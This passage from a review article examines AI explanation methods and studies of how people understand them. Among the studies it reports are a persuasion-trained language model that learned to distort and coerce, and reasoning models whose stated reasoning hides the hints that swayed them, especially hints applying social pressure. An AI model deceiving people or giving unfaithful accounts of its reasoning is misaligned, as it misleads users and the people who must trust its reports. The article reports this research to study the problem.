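These experiments, however, used simulated preferences. For chest X-rays, one simulated listener was a doctor who preferred clinical terms, and another was a patient who preferred everyday ones. The explainer learned to favour the vocabulary each one preferred, and the listeners' accuracy stayed about the same.

Teneggi and colleagues tested 40 real people and measured whether they understood the explanations rather than whether they liked them. Participants studied five bird species, then tried to name a species from the explainer's claims alone. When the explainer was trained only for fidelity, people recognised the American goldfinch 6% of the time, because claims like "solid belly" fit many birds. They recognised it 52% of the time when the explainer was also trained with a general listener, and 79% when the listener gave weight only to a bird's head, colours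 and patterns. But the explainer trained with the more specific listener did worse than the general version on the Wilson's warbler (36% against 60%), apparently because it left out the bill.

Explanations that took a listener into account helped people overall. But everyone got explanations from the same set of explainers, and nobody's own preferences affected what they saw, so the test doesn't show that people benefit from individual tailoring. The simulated listener also predicted real listeners' responses poorly. It always recognised the goldfinch from the general explanations, which worked for people only about half the time.

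Vineis and colleagues use a general-purpose language model in PONTE, but they control the facts it works from. Conventional methods first calculate how much each feature affected a prediction and which changes would have reversed it. The language model then writes an explanation to match four numbers between 0 and 1, which represent how technical, long, deep and practical the reader wants it to be. A program compares the figures in the text with the calculated ones and checks that the text mentions every feature that would have to change. A language model also rates the style. If the text fails any check, PONTE rewrites it, up to ten times.

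The reader can give feedback in ordinary words, and another language model converts it into a change Δ between −1 and 1 for each of the four numbers. Each new setting is the old one plus 0.2 × Δ. If the setting for technical language starts at 0.5 and a patient complains about jargon, Δ might be −1, which would lower the setting to 0.3.

The checks improved style and completeness the most, though the gains depended on which language model wrote the text. When GPT-OSS explained a diabetes risk in a single attempt, only 39% of its texts matched the requested style, compared with 94% under PONTE. Kimi's single attempts nearly always had the right style, but 20% of them left out a required feature, compared with 1% under PONTE. Wrong figures appeared in 1 to 4% of texts without the checks and in none with them.

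Vineis and colleagues' tests with people were small and measured only their opinions of the texts, not how well they understood them. Three people gave feedback to make the text suit a role they were playing, which took about two rounds when it worked. Another 17 played a patient, a clinician, a loan applicant or a bank officer, and mostly rated the texts clear and useful. The style they perceived was close to the intended one, but none of the 17 judged a text fitted to their own taste.

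*PREF-XAI* (Greco, Karolczak and colleagues, 2026) tailors explanations without a language model. Many if–then rules can describe the same decision, so the system learns which ones a person favours. The user ranks about 7 to 12 rules from most to least interesting, and the system looks for weights that reproduce this ranking. The weights cover the features a rule mentions, its length and two measures of how well the data support it. The system can then use these weights to rank all the other rules that fit the case.

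In an example about a benign tumour, a simulated user ranked ten rules, and the system correctly identified this user's five favourites, including two that the user had not ranked. But it misjudged the user's reasons. It gave no weight to how many cases a rule covers, which the user valued, and a lot of weight to a related statistic that the user hardly cared about.

These experiments used only simulated users, whose preferences followed the same kind of formula that the system assumes. There is therefore no evidence yet on whether real people like PREF-XAI's explanations or understand them better. Greco and colleagues leave studies with people to future work.

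### What happens when approval is the goal

Direct preference optimisation works the same way whether the preferred explanation is one that helped a listener or one that a reader clicked on. It has no information about why the reader clicked. If readers choose explanations because they sound confident, the model will learn to sound confident.

Training can also exaggerate a mild preference. In the standard theory behind the method, a fully trained system produces explanation u with a probability proportional to

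$$S_{\text{ref}}(u)\,e^{\,r(u)/\beta}$$

where S_ref is its probability before training, r measures how strongly people favour it, and β is the strength of the penalty for changing. Suppose 65% of readers prefer a confident sentence to one that mentions uncertainty, and the system starts out producing both equally often. The difference in r is ln(65/35), or about 0.62. With β at 0.6, the value Teneggi and colleagues used, the system would end up producing the confident sentence 74% of the time. With β at 0.1, it would do so 99.8% of the time, although a third of readers wanted the other one.

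How much people like an explanation has been a poor guide to how well they perform with it. In the driving simulator, people accepted more bad advice when the assistant followed only their preferences. In Tambwekar and Gombolay's study, people rated text more useful than a decision tree, though the tree led to better predictions.

Explanations from language models can produce a similar gap. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. Seeing its explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy barely changed, falling by 2 percentage points on some types of question and rising by up to 6 on others. Measuring only confidence would make these explanations look successful.

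*Can AI Help Explain AI?* reports that text from a language model increased people's trust in charts explaining AI by 0.26 points on a five-point scale, because they felt they understood the charts better. People with less experience of such charts gained more. This could help beginners, but they may also be the least able to notice when the text is wrong.

People may even favour reasoning because it is compelling rather than correct. In *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) gave one language model's reasoning to others after removing any stated answer. On medical calculations, the models then agreed with one another up to 66% of the time, compared with 25% without the reasoning, though sometimes they agreed on wrong answers. Fifteen researchers in computing or healthcare rated reasoning from four sources. Their ratings correlated more strongly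 with how well the reasoning made models agree than with how often it led to the right answer. Four sources are too few to establish a pattern, and many of the raters lacked the expertise to check the calculations, but so do many people who read explanations.

The risk of misleading people is clearest when a system's only goal is to persuade. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), a language model argued cases from the Old Bailey, a London criminal court, and was rewarded only for convincing a receiver. It learned to distort and coerce. Guidance on honest strategies and practice with honest examples helped at first, but the model soon returned to dishonest strategies. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* cites a 2025 experiment by Danry and colleagues in which people could find deliberately deceptive explanations more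 persuasive than accurate ones.

However, preference training doesn't always make a model more persuasive. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), ordinary training on persuasive examples increased a model's effect on people's attitudes by 0.30 standard deviations, but adding preference optimisation made no further difference. None of these studies trained a model to tailor explanations using real users' approval, so the size of the risk in that setting is unknown.

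### Clear explanations can invite wrong conclusions

A reader can understand everything an explanation states and still draw a conclusion it doesn't support. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2025) tested 200 people, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning, on four explanations of a medical risk prediction. For each explanation, people judged one statement that it gave enough information to confirm or reject and one that it didn't. For the latter, the correct answer was "cannot infer".

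People judged the settled statements correctly 85% of the time with a map of how the risk changes as two features vary, 68% with a bar chart of feature importance, 53% with a counterfactual sentence, and 50% with the model itself, shown as a tree or an equation. They were best at recognising what an explanation left open when it was the counterfactual sentence, but even then only 39% did so. The bar chart showed how important each feature was in general, but many people thought they could tell from it how a feature had affected one person's result. They were more confident than those who saw the chart's limits.

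Xuan and colleagues conclude that explanations that are easy to understand are also easier to misinterpret, but the evidence is mixed. People found the model itself hard to understand, yet they read too much into it about as often as they did with the two easiest displays. Making an explanation harder to understand therefore doesn't protect against misinterpretation.

In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about an AI that scores applications for a higher credit limit, to find the cause of such misreadings. Participants rarely noticed when an explanation couldn't answer a question. They made an assumption about how the explanation worked and answered anyway. One saw that three features had lowered an applicant's score and concluded that the applicant needed to increase them. Showing three explanations side by side didn't reliably correct these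 mistakes, because people tended to stick with one and treat the others as confirmation.

The researchers then built a chatbot, the Explanation Navigator, that checks each question against the limits of the explanation on the screen. If that explanation can't provide the answer, the chatbot explains why and then shows an explanation that can. A language model interprets the question and words the reply, but ordinary programs calculate the explanations.

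In an online study, 316 people saw either a feature-importance chart or curves showing how one applicant's score would change as a single feature varied. Some got only the explanation. Others asked at least ten questions of a chatbot, either the full version or one that only explained the limits. Everyone then answered questions about two new applicants without the chatbot:

| Correct answers | Explanation only | Limits explained | Full chatbot |
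|---|---|---|---|
| Chart, questions it can't answer | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Curves, questions they can't answer | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |
| Chart, questions it can answer | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |

People also improved on questions that were answerable from the chart, so they had not simply learned to say "cannot tell" every time. But those who used a chatbot spent five or six minutes longer on the study, and no group in the experiment used an ordinary chatbot. Extra time and attention may therefore explain part of the improvement. Even after using the full version, people got more than a third of the unanswerable questions wrong.

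People who learned about the chart's limits understood it better than those who got no help, but they rated it as less detailed. Training a system on those ratings would reward it for leaving the limits out. The ratings recovered with the full chatbot, which also showed people where to find the answer.

The Explanation Navigator responds to what the person has just asked. That question alone often reveals what they have misunderstood, so the system does not need a profile of their personality or tastes.

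### A fluent reason may not be the real one

Understanding an explanation doesn't help if the explanation isn't faithful, meaning that it doesn't reflect why the model gave its answer. Suppose a doctor asks a language model about an X-ray and mentions that she suspects pneumonia. The model agrees and points to a cloudy patch on the lung. The patch may be real and the explanation easy to follow, but the model may have agreed because of the doctor's remark rather than the patch.

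Researchers test whether a model's explanations are faithful by planting hints. *CRoS* (2026) describes one version, in which researchers start with questions that a model answers correctly, add a hint that suggests a wrong answer, and keep the cases where the model switches to that answer. The hint probably caused the switch, so a faithful explanation should mention it. The score is the share of these cases in which the model's reasoning acknowledges the hint's influence.

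*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced an open-weight reasoning model, a language model that writes out its reasoning before answering. In 55.4% of cases, the reasoning mentioned the hint but the final answer didn't. Only about a third of the final answers mentioned it. These figures are approximate because the study searched for keywords, and text can mention a hint without disclosing that the model followed it.

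*Lie to Me* (2026) found unfaithful reasoning in several families of models, though to very different degrees. Models were less likely to acknowledge hints that applied social pressure than hints that involved breaking a rule. This could be a particular problem for tailored explanations, because a system that learns about its users may also learn which answers they would like to hear.

### Keeping the facts fixed and testing understanding

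Designers can still tailor explanations to different readers despite these problems. They can calculate the facts separately, let the language model change only how it presents them, and choose the presentation by what readers understand rather than what they like. PONTE already does the first two. Vineis and colleagues argue that language models should translate explanations from other methods rather than come up with their own.

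A strict check protects the facts better than a score that trades them against usefulness. Under Teneggi and colleagues' formula, one false claim among six lowers the score by up to 0.17 points, while taking a listener from clueless to certain raises it by 0.2, so an explanation can score higher by including a false claim. On chest X-rays, explanations that took the listener into account contained fewer accurate claims than those that aimed only at fidelity. PONTE instead rejects any text with a wrong figure, even if the reader would like it.

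Even a strict check covers only what it can compare, so a text with all the right figures can still give the impression that lowering a patient's predicted risk is the same as preventing the disease. Rewording can also lose useful information, as Hong and Roth found when a language model turned evidence into a fluent sentence. PREF-XAI avoids rewording and uses only rules that no case in its data contradicts, but choosing among such rules can also mislead. A loan officer who believes that age matters most could rank rules about age highly and then see few rules about anything else.

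The facts may also be wrong from the start. PONTE relies on SHAP values and counterfactuals, which Vineis and colleagues assume are reliable. Teneggi and colleagues' measure of fidelity checks whether a claim is true of the picture, not whether the classifier used it. A goldfinch may have black wings even if the classifier recognised it by the branch it was sitting on. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest giving credit only for claims that a statistical test links to the classifier's decision.

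The best evidence that tailoring can improve understanding comes from *Learning from How Users Interpret* (2026), which tested different ways of ordering the information in explanations of recommendations. People answered 244 comprehension questions in each condition:

| Basis for the order | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The person's own past record | 86.5% |
| A profile from a language model | 73.0% |
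| Another person's record | 66.0% |
| The population as a whole | 63.9% |

If any personalised order had helped, one based on another person's record should have done well too. It was hardly better than the population order, so people seem to have benefited from their own order because it suited them in particular.

This is much stronger support for matching than a rise in satisfaction, but it concerns the order of information, not the choice between formats such as a tree and a sentence. The 22.6-point advantage over the population order may overstate the gain from matching, since another single order might have worked better for everyone. The questions tested whether people understood the explanation, so people could have answered them all correctly even if the explanation did not report why the system made its recommendation.
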